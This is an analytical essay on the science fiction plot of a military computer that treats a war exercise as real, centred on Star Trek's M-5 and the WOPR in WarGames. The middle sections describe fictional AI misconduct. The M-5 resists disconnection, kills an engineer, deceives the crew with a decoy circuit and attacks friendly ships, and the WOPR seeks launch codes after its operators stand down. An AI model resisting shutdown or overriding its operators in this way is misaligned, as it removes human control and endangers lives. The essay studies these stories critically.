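# The war-game computer that takes an exercise for a real battle in science fiction

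## War games, military computers and the outline of the story

In a stock science fiction plot, a military computer cannot distinguish a war game from a real war. Its owners enter it in a war game to test or train it, it fights as if the battle were real, and the people around it find they cannot turn it off. The plot took its familiar shape in 1968, when an episode of the American television series *Star Trek* put an experimental computer, the M-5, in command of a starship for a fleet exercise. The other famous case is the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a war-planning computer called the WOPR plays at nuclear war while connected to real missiles. Later films, novels and games have used variations of the plot.

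Real armed forces train with the weapons they would use in battle, and the plot makes little sense without some idea of how they keep exercises separate from combat.

### Games, exercises and simulations

A war game is a contest that imitates war. Players can hold one on a map, in a computer or, in the loose everyday sense, with real ships and troops. Professionals disagree about what the term covers. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 1998) glossary of simulation terms describes a game in which participants pursue a military objective with fixed resources and constraints, for example by making battlefield decisions whose results a computer works out. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions* includes a broad definition from the US military's dictionary, which allows a simulation of opposing forces "by whatever means", and two narrower ones from the analyst Peter Perla, who excludes games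 that involve actual forces. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, calls the usual definition vague because it covers exercises and every kind of warfare modelling.

Science fiction uses "war game" in the loose sense. By Perla's definition, the M-5 never plays a war game, because the ships around it are real and have crews aboard. It joins an exercise, or drill, which is a rehearsal of combat with real people and equipment in which nobody intends any harm. A live-fire exercise also uses real ammunition. Forces usually hold one on an empty range and shoot at derelict vehicles, old ships or remotely controlled drones. The ammunition is lethal, so safety depends on where people aim it.

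In a command post exercise, the commander, staff and communications are real, but the forces they direct are simulated. From inside the headquarters, such an exercise could look much like a war.

A simulation is a model of events, usually run on a computer. Its results stay inside the model unless something connects the model to the world, as often happens. The DoD's definition of a computer simulation includes "interfaces to real-world equipment" as something a simulation may involve.

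The US military classifies simulations by whether the people and the equipment are real. In a live simulation, such as an ordinary field exercise, real people operate real systems. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated systems; real people may enter orders but don't help determine the outcome. The Department of Defense gives "constructive simulation" as a synonym for "war game", which again excludes the fleet manoeuvres in the television episode.

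DoD itself calls this scheme problematic. The categories are not clearly divided, and the scheme has no name for simulated people working real equipment, for which DoD's example is smart vehicles. The M-5 belongs in this unnamed category because it stands in for the crew of a real ship with real weapons.

Some of these activities also differ in speed. Many constructive war games run as fast as the computer allows, whereas a training exercise with people in it has to keep pace with them. A machine could in principle recognize a fast-running game by comparing game time with real time, but this would not reveal a live exercise, where events happen at the speed of battle.

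A war game also needs someone to decide who has won. In the "free" Kriegsspiel, a form of war game from the years after 1870, the two sides explained their plans to an umpire, who used precedent, experience and debate to judge which would win. The Naval Postgraduate School remarks that people now usually assume the rules are in computer code, though a human umpire can still apply common sense where the rules are loose. An umpire can also see that a game has gone wrong and halt it. DoD calls the ability to stop an exercise and restart it from some point along the way "controllability", and the fictional machines take that ability away.

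### How people mark an exercise as unreal

Participants in a drill need to know which orders and which casualties are pretend. An exercise marker is anything that shows them this, such as a spoken codeword, a label on the data, a limit on weapon power or a blank cartridge. The most common marker is the word "exercise", repeated. An American radio amateur who signs as K4CJX instructs participants in an emergency-message drill to state "EXERCISE, EXERCISE EXERCISE" on their forms. Military operators also repeat the word, and *ACP 121(G)*, a communications manual that allied forces share, has a paragraph on exercise communications.

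During an exercise, people need a way to say that something is real. British and Canadian forces say "no duff", which the Government of Canada's *Air Force life*, a page of service slang, explains as "Real, not an exercise or practice". A contributor to *a stupid question*, a thread on a Canadian military forum, says the phrase distinguishes real casualties from the simulated ones that an exercise may well include for people to treat. Another poster adds that all other stations should stop transmitting when they hear it. These posts are informal evidence, but they fit the recorded usage. A Way with Words' *no duff*, a dictionary entry, quotes a 2008 British newspaper report of a soldier shouting the words from a burning aircraft. Civil planners give real messages priority. The State of Oregon's *EXPLAN TEMPLATE APPENDIX C COMMUNICATIONS PLAN*, a form for organisers of emergency drills, forbids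 exercise messages from interfering with real emergency traffic under any circumstances.

These markers depend on a shared default. On an ordinary day, a message is real unless it carries the word "exercise". During a drill, people assume a casualty report is pretend until somebody says "no duff". People know which default applies from the briefing, the calendar and their colleagues' behaviour. A computer has its own calculations and the messages it receives, which together make up what DoD calls the "world view" of a participant in a simulation. If nobody has told the computer that an exercise has begun, or if it cannot act on that information, it cannot use the absence of a "no duff" call as a sign that a report is pretend. People also miss the signs, and exercises have caused real alarms.

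### What the public knew about military computers

By the time the M-5 appeared, newspapers had been writing about computerised defence for a decade. The US Air Force opened the first centre of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, in 1958. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to windowless concrete blockhouses, where very large IBM computers combined them into one picture of the sky. Operators selected aircraft on their screens with a light gun, and the system could steer interceptors towards them. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, began work in 1957 and relied on this network. In the mid-1960s, NORAD moved its operations centre into a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

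"Semi-automatic" meant that people still decided whether to attack. The usual phrase today is "human in the loop", which means that a machine cannot take a given action, such as firing, until a person approves it. (The DoD's glossary uses the phrase more loosely, for any model that requires human participation.) The stories begin when somebody proposes removing that person.

The public knew nuclear war gaming partly through the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the Air Force. Its analysts played out crises and nuclear exchanges on paper and on computers. One of them, Herman Kahn, became famous for *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in which he compared possible post-war worlds by how many millions had died. Stanley Kubrick parodied RAND as the "Bland Corporation" in his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964).

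RAND also ran exercises that were closer to the plot. In the early 1950s its researchers built a mock air-defence centre and had crews respond to invented raids. The Air Force turned the method into a training programme, and the group behind it left RAND in 1957 to become the System Development Corporation, which wrote programs for SAGE. Crews could then practise at their own working consoles against simulated bombers. Scriptwriters may not have known of this, but the stories depend on the same equipment being used for drills and for war, and that was ordinary practice before anyone filmed them.

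### The story in five steps

In its full form the plot runs as follows.

1. People give a machine command for a test. The machine has real equipment under its control, and the test is supposed to show whether it can replace a human crew or commander.
2. It performs well. This step is easy to overlook, but it gives the officers a reason to trust the machine and to leave their own people with less to do.
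3. It treats the exercise as combat. Some machines seem to mistake the drill for a war, and others have no place in their workings for the difference. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, an online essay about computers in the series, traces the M-5's downfall to poor awareness of context and an overly literal reading of its programming.
4. It resists its operators, the people who run, supervise or serve beside it and who are supposed to be able to stop it. A machine that believes itself in battle has some reason to do so, since an attempt to cut its power looks much like an enemy attack.
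5. It stops. The cause may be force, a trick, an argument or a conclusion that the machine reaches by itself.

The best-known works and others like them fit this outline to varying degrees. The selection is far from complete, and another reader might well mark some of the rows differently.

| Year | Work | Steps present | Where it departs from the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | *Fail-Safe*, novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler (film 1964) | Some: 3 in part | A fault turns an alert into an attack; no machine holds command |
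| 1966 | *Colossus*, novel by D. F. Jones (film 1970) | Some: 2 and 4 | Command is permanent, and the machine makes no mistake about what is real |
| 1967 | "A Taste of Armageddon", *Star Trek* episode | Some: 2 and 5 | The computers work as intended, and people do the killing |
| 1968 | "The Ultimate Computer", *Star Trek* episode with the M-5 | All five | None |
| 1979 | *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, novel by James P. Hogan | Some: 1, 2, 4 and 5; 3 in part | The experimenters provoke the machine on purpose |
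| 1983 | *WarGames*, film with the WOPR | Some: 3, 4 and 5; 1 and 2 in part | Command is permanent, and an outsider starts the game |
| 1985 | *Ender's Game*, novel by Orson Scott Card | None | A boy takes a war for a game |
| 2016 | *Kill Command*, film | Some: 1, 3 and 4; 5 in part | The machines hunt the soldiers who came to train with them |

Only one work has all five steps without qualification, so the outline is almost a summary of a single television episode. *WarGames*, which most people would probably name first, fits it less well. The machine stories after 1968 share a narrower pattern, in which an exercise or game starts to have real consequences and the operators cannot take back control.

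### Stories that resemble it

The novel *Fail-Safe* came out in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. An unidentified aircraft sets off a routine alert, and American bombers fly to their holding points. The aircraft turns out to be harmless, but an equipment fault sends one group of bombers the order to attack Moscow. The crews have been trained to ignore any voice that tries to recall them after that order, because an enemy could imitate it, so they ignore their own president. The novel has a routine procedure that turns into a war and a recall that fails, but no machine that judges anything. It is more about procedure than about computers.

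In *Colossus*, the United States hands its nuclear missiles to a defence computer with plenty of judgement and deliberately makes the handover irrevocable. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, insists on a link with it, and uses the missiles to enforce its demands. It then rules the world to prevent war, which is the task its builders gave it. No exercise takes place, and Colossus understands its situation correctly. One way to tell this plot from that of the mistaken war-game computer is to ask whether the machine would stop if it learned the facts. A computer that had only mistaken a drill for a battle would have no reason to go on fighting, but Colossus already knows the facts. In practice the plots are hard to distinguish at the fourth step, because an operator who finds the off switch guarded cannot easily tell whether the machine is mistaken or knows what it is doing.

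Two other stories reverse the error, so that a real war is fought as a game. In "A Taste of Armageddon" the planets Eminiar VII and Vendikar have fought for centuries by computer simulation. A treaty obliges each side to kill the people whom the computers list as casualties, and the victims walk into disintegration chambers. The crew of the starship Enterprise face the same death after a simulated hit. The people of Eminiar know that the attacks are simulated, but the treaty requires real deaths. *Star Trek (1966-69)* describes the inhabitants as having become extensions of the simulations. Captain Kirk wrecks the computers, on the theory that both planets will make peace once war threatens them with physical destruction. In *Ender's Game*, which Card expanded from a 1977 story, the gifted boy Ender Wiggin believes that he is fighting practice battles on a simulator. His teachers have connected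 it to real fleets, and he destroys the enemy's home world in what he thinks is his final examination. They deceive him because they doubt that he would give the same orders if he knew. The M-5 makes the opposite mistake and uses real weapons in an exercise. *WarGames* has something of both, since the WOPR goes on playing its game while connected to real missiles.

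## Star Trek's M-5, the computer that answers a drill with full weapons

"The Ultimate Computer", which NBC broadcast on 8 March 1968, follows the whole outline but does not make entirely clear what the machine gets wrong. The M-5 fights one drill exactly as it should, then destroys a harmless freighter when no drill is going on, and then attacks the fleet. Any explanation of the attack on the fleet must also account for the two earlier events.

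### A ship with twenty people aboard

Starfleet, the space navy of the series, orders the starship Enterprise to a space station without saying why. Commodore Robert Wesley comes aboard and tells Captain Kirk that the ship will test a new computer, the M-5. It is to run the whole ship during a set of practice missions, including a mock battle against ships under Wesley's command. All but twenty of the Enterprise's usual crew of about four hundred leave, and Kirk's part is to sit back and let the machine do the work.

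Richard Daystrom, who built the M-5, transformed computer science by the age of twenty-four, and Starfleet's ships still run on his early designs. He concedes that the M-1 to M-4 were not entirely successful. *Episode Review of Star Trek* (2008), an online review, calls the trial premature because nothing suggests that the M-5 has ever commanded a ship outside a simulation. The reviewer can see how Daystrom might have talked Starfleet into it by force of personality. The arrangements for the mock battle look just as rash, because the Enterprise keeps its real weapons and only a power setting makes them safe to fire at friendly ships. The M-5 controls that setting, since it runs everything on the ship.

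The M-5's early work is good, if a little odd. It steers the ship into orbit around a planet and recommends a landing party. Kirk would send the chief geologist, but the M-5 picks a less experienced man who once served on merchant ships in the area. It leaves out Kirk and the ship's doctor, McCoy, as "non-essential personnel". Power and life support go off on two decks, and Daystrom says this is because nobody was using them. Soon the sickbay shuts down too. The computer also draws more and more power, which Daystrom attributes to its heavier workload.

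### From the first drill to the attack on the fleet

Two starships, the Lexington and the Excalibur, approach without warning. Wesley, aboard the Lexington, announces an unscheduled drill for the M-5. According to *Final Frontier Friday The Ultimate Computer*, a 2018 article about the episode, the drill uses phasers, the series' beam weapons, at one hundredth of full power. The announcement and the reduced power mark the fight as an exercise, and the M-5 observes both. It manoeuvres faster than a human crew could and wins with only minor damage to the Enterprise.

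Wesley commands the opposing side and acts as umpire. He awards the M-5 the victory and sends his regards to "Captain Dunsel". In Starfleet cadet slang, a dunsel is a part that serves no useful purpose. Kirk leaves the bridge without a word.

The next ship they meet, the Woden, is a slow, automated ore freighter with no crew and no part in the exercise. The M-5 changes course towards it, speeds up, destroys it with photon torpedoes and returns to its earlier course. Kirk and his officers try to take the controls during the attack but can't. Daystrom blames a defect in the control panel and points out that the freighter was only a machine. Kirk replies that there could just as easily have been people on it.

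Kirk calls off the test, but the M-5 defends itself against disconnection, and an engineer, Ensign Harper, dies trying to cut its power. When the main force for the war games arrives, the computer still controls the ship, and the crew cannot send a warning.

The force consists of the Lexington, the Excalibur, the Hood and the Potemkin. Wesley again announces a drill, and the M-5 acknowledges. Kirk doubts that the computer will treat the encounter as a drill, but Daystrom assures him that it will. The M-5 then fires full-power phasers at ships that have no reason to expect it. Fifty-three people die on the Lexington, a figure that Sixties City, a website about the 1960s, also gives. Another attack kills everyone left on the Excalibur. Wesley holds Kirk responsible and asks Starfleet for permission to destroy the Enterprise.

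Retellings differ on the details. *Episode Review of Star Trek* puts Wesley on the Excalibur and has the M-5 use phasers on the freighter Woden. *The Ultimate Computer (episode)*, a sivegame.netlify.app copy of an article from the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, puts him on the Lexington and has the M-5 use torpedoes. These differences matter less than when the Woden is destroyed. Memory Alpha itself counts the freighter among the losses of the battle drills, but the M-5 destroys it between drills, when there is no mock attack to misread.

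### Whether the M-5 is mistaken

The M-5 doesn't quite fit the idea of a computer that mistakes a war game for a war. It handled the first drill correctly, and *Episode Review of Star Trek* says that before the second it signals back as if it knows the situation is a game. The review still concludes that the M-5 wrongly saw the ships as a threat.

Both observations could be right. A radio acknowledgement shows that a message has arrived, but very little about what the receiver will do with it. A computer could send one routinely while another part of it classed the ships as hostile. The M-5 could also be lying, since it has already shown it can deceive by fooling the crew with a decoy circuit. But nobody in the episode accuses it of deceiving Wesley, and the story gives it no motive for an ambush if it knew it was safe.

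Daystrom's attempt to reason with the M-5 during the battle is better evidence. He tells it that the ships are not enemies. It answers that it is programmed to protect itself and that the ships attacked it. This is half true, since they had come to stage a mock attack, but the M-5 leaves out that the attack could not have hurt it.

The M-5 keeps fighting after its designer, Daystrom, tells it that the ships are friendly. If it were merely mistaken, learning this should have stopped it. It stops later, when Kirk gets it to scan the Excalibur and it finds nobody alive, so it is responding to the killing rather than to evidence that the battle was a drill. Perhaps it did not believe Daystrom, though he was the person aboard it had most reason to trust.

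The M-5 seems to misjudge danger more than it misunderstands drills, since it attacks the fleet after a drill has been announced but also attacks the Woden when none has. This doesn't explain why it behaved so well in its first drill.

The M-5 may have learned the wrong lesson from the first drill, in which two ships attacked without warning and it won praise for hitting back quickly. The next time a ship appeared, the M-5 fired first. Daystrom tells McCoy that the machine is "growing, learning". When McCoy says that it is learning to kill, Daystrom replies that it is learning to defend itself, which he considers quite different. A lesson from the drill would explain the order of events, but no character connects Daystrom's remark with the drill, and the M-5 had identified the Woden as a freighter before it fired.

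### Survival, a copied mind or literal programming

Most viewers have explained the M-5's response by the way it was built. According to powerpop.blog (2023), the M-5 reacts this way to avoid being shut down. The blog compares it with HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which opened less than a month after the episode aired. Memory Alpha heads its entry with the M-5's line "This unit must survive" and claims that an instinct for self-preservation became dominant during the drills.

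Much of the episode fits this reading. The M-5 takes more and more power, surrounds itself with a force field and kills the man who tries to unplug it. Its attack on the Woden is harder to explain this way. The slow, uncrewed freighter is no danger to the M-5, and destroying it gives Kirk an urgent reason to disconnect the computer. The M-5 also does not need full power to survive against ships whose phasers are turned down for a drill.

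The ending is a bigger difficulty for the idea that survival overrode everything else in the M-5, because the computer gives itself up out of guilt once Kirk has shown it what it did. The M-5 also describes survival as a means of protecting humanity. Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer*, a recap of the episode, notes that the M-5 says it must survive for this purpose, and that this is basically Daystrom's earlier speech about preserving lives.

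The echo has a cause within the story. Pressed by Kirk, Daystrom explains that he impressed human "engrams", or memory patterns, on the M-5's circuits, and he later admits that they are his own. He did this to answer the objection that a starship needs human judgement in command. But his own judgement is impaired. He has spent some twenty-five years trying to match his early success, and he believes his colleagues laugh at him behind his back. McCoy observes that Daystrom treats the computer like a child he would protect even if it killed someone. When Daystrom tries to talk the M-5 out of the attack, he ends up telling it "You are great" and then "I am great", and breaks down.

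Daystrom also sees enemies where there are none. *Episode Review of Star Trek* points out that he immediately assumes on arrival that the ship's officers are against him, although Spock, the first officer, admires his work. The M-5 makes much the same error about the Woden and the fleet. The review does not draw that parallel, but it does trace the M-5's flaw to Daystrom's mind. In comments added in 2025, it compares the M-5 with generative AI models, which similarly absorb errors and biases from their training material.

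Spock supports this explanation within the story. He finds the M-5's behaviour illogical and almost human in its pattern, and in sivegame.netlify.app's summary he also calls its self-preservation a probable consequence of the copied engrams. If he is right, Daystrom passed on his will to survive, and the two readings are compatible. This would also explain the ending, where the M-5 can feel guilty about murder because Daystrom would. TrekToday's review *The Ultimate Computer* notes that Kirk convicts the machine by Daystrom's own ethical beliefs.

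The explanation is still hard to accept. Daystrom is touchy and vain, but he attacks nobody until his breakdown, and he never confuses a drill with a battle. The viewer has to assume that a grievance that makes a man unpleasant will make a warship murderous. That may be a fair assumption, since a warship can do much more damage than a man.

Steve Anderson's *Star Trek (1966-69)* attributes the M-5's behavior to literal programming with no grasp of context. That fits the power cuts on the decks well. Turning off power to empty rooms follows an instruction to save energy literally, but anyone who knew what a sickbay is for would leave its power on. The explanation fits the choice of landing party less well, because the M-5 gave more weight to a man's experience of the area than to his rank, which shows a decent grasp of context.

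Anderson's reading of the M-5 as too literal does not fit the second drill well. A machine that took the word "drill" literally would have turned its phasers down to one hundredth power and left them there. The decoy circuit does not fit that reading either. Anderson also blames the "unstable emotional profile" that Daystrom gave the computer, but his essay does not explain how the M-5 can be both too literal and too much like a troubled man.

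The text best supports the explanation that the M-5 acted as it did because Daystrom had copied his own mind into it. Daystrom admits to the copying, Spock reasons from it, and Kirk relies on it to stop the machine. This evidence doesn't settle what the M-5 understood by the word "drill", and the writers may never have decided.

### How the script came about

The critical essay *Die Maschinenmensch*, from Eruditorum Press, criticizes the script because it tends to contradict itself, and attributes this to heavy rewriting. The essay says the episode contains two stories that probably did not belong in the same script.

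The older story came from Laurence N. Wolfe, a mathematician and *Star Trek* fan fascinated by computers. The series did not normally accept unsolicited work, but according to *Final Frontier Friday The Ultimate Computer*, Wolfe knew the science fiction writer Ray Bradbury, who passed the script to Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*. Roddenberry read it as a favour, and he also hoped to persuade Bradbury to write for him. The producers thought it better than the average first draft. It was also cheap to film, since it needed only the existing Enterprise sets, and the producer John Meredyth Lucas decided to direct it himself.

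Wolfe's version was mostly about Daystrom and the M-5, and the regular crew barely appeared. After a long meeting and many notes, he handed in a revision that reportedly did little more than move some commas. Dorothy (D. C.) Fontana, one of the show's most experienced writers, then rebuilt the story around Kirk and his fear that a machine would replace him.

The surviving papers confirm the outline. The Online Archive of California's *Finding aid for the Gene Roddenberry Star Trek Television Series Collection PASC.0062* lists an annotated 68-page teleplay by Wolfe, dated 9 November 1967, and letters and memos from 13 October to 13 December. Bradbury is not among the correspondents it lists for this episode, but that proves little, because friends can do each other a favour without writing a memo about it.

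The dates also show how fast Fontana had to work. According to sivegame.netlify.app's timeline, her first draft dates from 1 December and filming began on 7 December. Lucas was still revising pages on 11 and 13 December, and the shoot ended on the 14th. The copy of the script at Cal State Fullerton's *Wolfe, Laurence N* is dated 5 to 11 December, which agrees with this. With six days to turn a story about an inventor into one about a captain, Fontana might well have left something unresolved in the inventor's half, and the M-5's view of the second drill could be an example.

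One of the episode's strengths is William Marshall, a Black actor who was cast by chance and gave Daystrom much of his authority. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2015) quotes him as saying that the part was originally for a white actor and that his agent suggested him to Roddenberry. It also cites the novelist Robert J. Sawyer on how much it meant in the 1960s to hear Kirk call a Black man "sir".

### The captain's job

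Fontana's half of the script is about automation. The drills test the M-5, but they also test whether anyone still needs Kirk. Kirk wonders aloud to McCoy whether he is just afraid of losing his job to a computer. McCoy answers that everyone feels sorry for another man who loses his job to a machine, but that people will always feel differently when the job is their own.

Many viewers had heard this argument before. The m0vie blog connects the episode to the American debate about "technological unemployment", particularly Donald Michael's 1962 pamphlet *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*. Michael predicted that in twenty years computers would do all the work, leaving jobs only for the technicians who kept them running. Anderson finds the same worries in *Desk Set* (1957), a film comedy about office researchers who expect a computer to replace them.

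The name of M-5's inventor, Daystrom, may also allude to automation. powerpop.blog points to Daystrom Systems, a firm that installed a computer at the Little Gypsy power plant in Louisiana in 1961. The blog says this was the first computer to control a power plant from startup to shutdown. The connection is a guess, but the name would suit a man who wants a computer to run a starship.

Daystrom makes a good argument that men would no longer need to die in space or on some alien world if machines did the exploring. The m0vie blog calls this arguably more utopian than anything the series had offered until then, and notes that *Star Trek* could hardly answer it after killing so many minor crew members for suspense. Spock offers a reply of sorts after the first drill, when he tells Kirk that a starship also runs on loyalty to one man, which nothing can replace. The speech is moving, but in it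 Spock expresses his feelings more than he addresses whether the computer can command.

Once the M-5 has killed hundreds of people, nobody has to decide whether a computer that passed every test should replace Kirk as captain. The story would have been harder to resolve if the M-5 had passed the second drill too.

### "The Human Computer"

Three years earlier, the American submarine adventure series *Voyage to the Bottom of the Sea* had shown a computer in charge of a warship during an exercise. In the episode "The Human Computer", broadcast on 15 February 1965, a new computer runs the submarine Seaview in a war game without its crew, while Captain Lee Crane stays aboard to observe. The computer works, and the danger comes from a saboteur who has hidden on the submarine.

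The premise is almost the same as that of "The Ultimate Computer", and Wolfe could have seen the earlier episode before writing his script, though the usual accounts trace the script only to his interest in computers. Automation is dangerous on the Seaview because it leaves Crane alone with an enemy and nobody to help him, whereas the Enterprise still has twenty people aboard and the danger is that the ship no longer obeys them.

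A human villain also keeps the exercise simple, because the Seaview's computer needs no motive and Crane can end the threat by dealing with the intruder. *Star Trek* moves the threat into the computer, so the audience has to wonder how the machine interprets the ships in front of it. Even so, the writers do not quite blame the computer, because the M-5's faults come from Daystrom, who has put a copy of his own troubled mind in command of the ship.

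## WarGames and the simulator connected to the missiles

In *WarGames* (1983), the US military tests whether its missile crews will launch nuclear missiles when ordered to, without telling them it is a test. Some of them fail, so the military gives the job to a computer. Starfleet, by contrast, tested the M-5 itself to see whether it could replace a crew.

### The men who would not turn the key

Two officers arrive in a snowstorm at a farmhouse that hides the entrance to an underground launch centre. A warning light comes on during their routine checks, and they clear it by tapping it. Then another alarm sounds and an order to launch arrives. Each man has a key, and they must turn the keys together. The older officer takes his hand off his key and whispers that he is sorry, while the younger one points a gun at him and shouts at him to turn it.

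The order was a test. According to Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007), an article about the film, 22 per cent of the crews failed to launch. A plot summary on IMDb calls the test a "secret live fire exercise", but it wasn't live fire in the usual sense, since nobody meant to launch a missile. The military deliberately left the exercise marker off the order, because a crew that knew it was practising would have turned its keys without hesitating.

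The refusals look like a weak safeguard against nuclear war, since the other 78 per cent of crews would still have launched. Fewer than 22 per cent of the men may have refused, because one man can stop a launch. If all the officers were equally likely to refuse and decided independently, a refusal rate of about 12 per cent would be enough to stop 22 per cent of the crews.

John McKittrick, a computer specialist at NORAD, tells visiting officials that the men refused because "they knew what it meant to turn the key". His remedy, as quoted by the technology news site IT Brew, is "Get the men out of the loop." General Beringer, who commands the base, objects. *Falken's Maze* (Grasso 2016), an essay on the film's Cold War background, describes him as wanting to keep "our boys" involved in the decision. McKittrick wins, and the military replaces the launch crews with a computer.

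Grasso also reads the film as a parable about lost factory jobs, which would put the missile crews in the same position as Captain Kirk. But Daystrom believed that the M-5 would do a captain's job better, whereas McKittrick wants to replace the crews because a computer won't hesitate. He doesn't claim that it would be wiser than they are about whether to fire.

A few relays could have done that, but the officials give the job to the WOPR, a computer that also chooses the strategy. The name usually stands for War Operation Plan Response, though SF Encyclopedia expands it as War Operations Programmed Response. McKittrick's assistant, Paul Richter, explains that it plays war games constantly, using available information on the state of the world. It works out how the Soviets would respond to each American move, counts the dead and "looks for ways to improve the score". The Department of Defense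 would call this a constructive simulation.

The scientist Stephen Falken designed the program for a sensible purpose. In dialogue reproduced by Movie Mistakes, a website about film errors and quotations, he explains that he wanted to "practise nuclear war without destroying ourselves" and let computers learn from mistakes too dangerous for people to make. A program that learns this way has to lose many wars. Those losses are harmless while the wars are only simulated, but McKittrick's reform connects the program to the missiles. After that, the computer lacks only the launch codes it would need to turn a bad move into a real launch.

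### A boy looking for a computer game

David Lightman is a bright, lazy schoolboy in Seattle who has already broken into his school's computer to improve his grades. He wants an early look at a games company's new products, so he sets his computer to dial every number in the company's area and record which ones reach another computer. Purdue cyberTAP's *war games and grim warnings*, an article from a university cybersecurity programme, says people called this hammer dialling or demon dialling before the film made "war dialing" the usual name.

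One of the machines that answer does not identify itself. It offers David a list of games that begins with Falken's Maze, includes chess and poker, and ends with "Theaterwide Biotoxic and Chemical Warfare" and "Global Thermonuclear War". Two older hackers tell him that programmers often leave themselves a secret password. David reads up on Falken in libraries and guesses that the password is Joshua, the name of Falken's dead son. The computer greets him as Professor Falken and suggests "a nice game of chess", but David insists on Global Thermonuclear War.

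David takes the Soviet side and targets American cities, including Las Vegas. At NORAD, under Cheyenne Mountain, Soviet missiles appear on the big screens and the officers prepare for war. The alarm ends after David breaks the connection. A University of Padua study sheet quotes dialogue from the film in which McKittrick later describes the damage. On DEFCON, the US alert scale, 5 means peace and 1 means world war. McKittrick says the level is still at 4 because of David's "stunt" and might have reached 1 if NORAD had not caught the mistake in time.

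David learns from the television news what he has done and stops playing, but Joshua, as the characters call the program, telephones him to continue. The FBI then arrests David and takes him to NORAD, where nobody believes that the computer is generating the new Soviet bombers and submarines on the screens. He escapes, finds Falken living on an island under another name, and talks him into coming back.

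They return during what looks like an all-out Soviet attack. Falken tells Beringer that the screens show "a computer-enhanced hallucination" and persuades him to wait. When the missiles should have landed, NORAD calls three of the bases they were supposed to hit. All three answer, so the officers cancel the retaliation. The WOPR then starts trying to work out the launch codes so it can fire the American missiles itself.

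### Two confusions

The officers in the film believe that simulated missiles are real, while the computer keeps pursuing the goal of a game after everyone else has stopped playing. The film gives good grounds for treating these as different problems, but summaries tend to blame everything on one fault in the machine. History of Information's *"WarGames", an Early Science Fiction Film Focusing on Hacking and War Games Simulations* quotes a typical one, in which the computer is "unable to tell the difference between simulation and reality" and so tries to start a world war. The quoted phrase would describe the officers quite accurately.

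The officers' mistake is understandable, because the war room's screens can show both what radar and satellites have detected and what the WOPR has made up, with no label to distinguish the two. David's game in effect turns the war room into a command post exercise that nobody has told the officers about. NORAD's own missile crews had gone through much the same thing in the farmhouse. The officers can correct their mistake, though, because they can check the screens without relying on the computer, by telephoning a base to hear whether anyone picks up.

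That call does not stop the WOPR. The most dangerous part of the crisis begins when the bases answer and everyone in the room finally knows that no attack has taken place. The crisis therefore did not come only from a misunderstanding about Soviet missiles.

It is unclear whether the WOPR means to deceive the officers. Frightening them would be a good way to get its missiles launched, and it starts looking for the codes only when they decline to retaliate, which suggests that the codes are a fallback. But the rules of the game could also explain what it shows them. David chose the Soviet Union, which left the computer with the United States, so in the game the American missiles are its own pieces and NORAD is its own headquarters. It may put the Soviet moves on the war-room screens simply because the game displays the enemy's moves there.

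On either explanation, the American side of the game is real because of McKittrick's reform. In an ordinary simulation, both sides would be imaginary. Here the Soviet missiles exist only as data, which the program has to keep generating after David leaves, while the American missiles are in their silos with fuel and warheads.

The film never explains why the WOPR's earlier games set off no alarm, although Richter says it has already fought World War III time and time again. Perhaps it played most of those games before anybody connected it to the silos, or perhaps games started by the staff carry some label that a game started with Falken's old password does not. This gap is as big as the lack of an explanation for the M-5's good behaviour in its first drill.

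### "What's the difference?"

The best-known exchange in the film takes place at NORAD, when David is alone with a terminal. He asks whether the program, Joshua, is still playing the game. It replies, "Of course," says it expects to reach DEFCON 1 and release its missiles in 28 hours, and offers him projected kill ratios. David reads that 72 million people will die and 69 per cent of housing will be destroyed. He types, "Is this a game or is it real?" Joshua answers, "What's the difference?"

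The lines just before Joshua's reply cast doubt on the view, held by many viewers, that the machine has mistaken its game for a war. David asks about "the game", and Joshua agrees that it is playing one. If it believed the Soviets were attacking, it would have every reason to correct him. When Daystrom told the M-5 that the ships around it were not enemies, it insisted that they had attacked it. Joshua, by contrast, correctly accepts that it is playing a game, but sees no reason why that should affect the missiles.

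The other possibility is that the program's goal never referred to reality. When David asks over the telephone what its primary goal is, it answers that the goal is to win the game. Winning depends on the score, which comes from the program's own estimates of who would die. On this account, the question "Is it real?" is irrelevant to the program's goal, and "What's the difference?" is a fair reply. The ending supports this reading, since Joshua stops after it learns from tic-tac-toe that some games can't be won, without receiving any new information about the Soviet Union.

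One objection is that a program whose goal lies wholly inside the game shouldn't need real launch codes, since it could mark its missiles as launched and carry on. The answer may be that it no longer has a pretend version of that move, because McKittrick's engineers connected its launch order to the silos, and the order takes effect only with the codes. To a program whose only goal is to complete its move, the codes are one more obstacle in the game. SF Encyclopedia's summary supports this, because it describes the WOPR as the computer that would start a third world war, when required, by following the same scenarios that David has found on the list of games. If the game and the war plan are one program, there may be no difference between them that Joshua could look up.

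The 28 hours fit this too. A computer has no need to spend more than a day on an imaginary war, and by the end of the film Joshua is running through whole wars in seconds. The game with David moves at the pace of the world outside, where bombers take hours to cross an ocean and officers take time to raise an alert. Something ties it to real events, even if the program has no idea of what they mean to the people in them. (The scriptwriters also needed time for David to find Falken, which is probably the truer explanation.)

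So "error" is not quite the right word for what is wrong with Joshua. Its one plain mistake about the world is to take David for Falken because he has the password. That mistake does not send it after the launch codes, since it would have played the same game against Falken himself.

### How scholars have read the line

Scholars have mostly taken Joshua's answer as a sign of immaturity. Paul Edwards, a historian of computing, wrote in *The Closed World* (1996) that Joshua has "neither comprehension of, nor stakes in, reality" and is "like a game-playing child". The literary scholar Naomi Mandel quotes Edwards and disagrees with him in *Is this a game, or is it real?* (2021).

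Edwards's claim about stakes is stronger than the one about comprehension. Nobody Joshua cares about will die in Seattle, and Joshua, unlike the M-5, shows no sign of fearing for itself. The claim about comprehension is somewhat too broad. Joshua traces David by telephone, tracks the alert level and works towards codes that open real silos, so it can evidently navigate the world, but it has no sense of why the world should matter more than the score.

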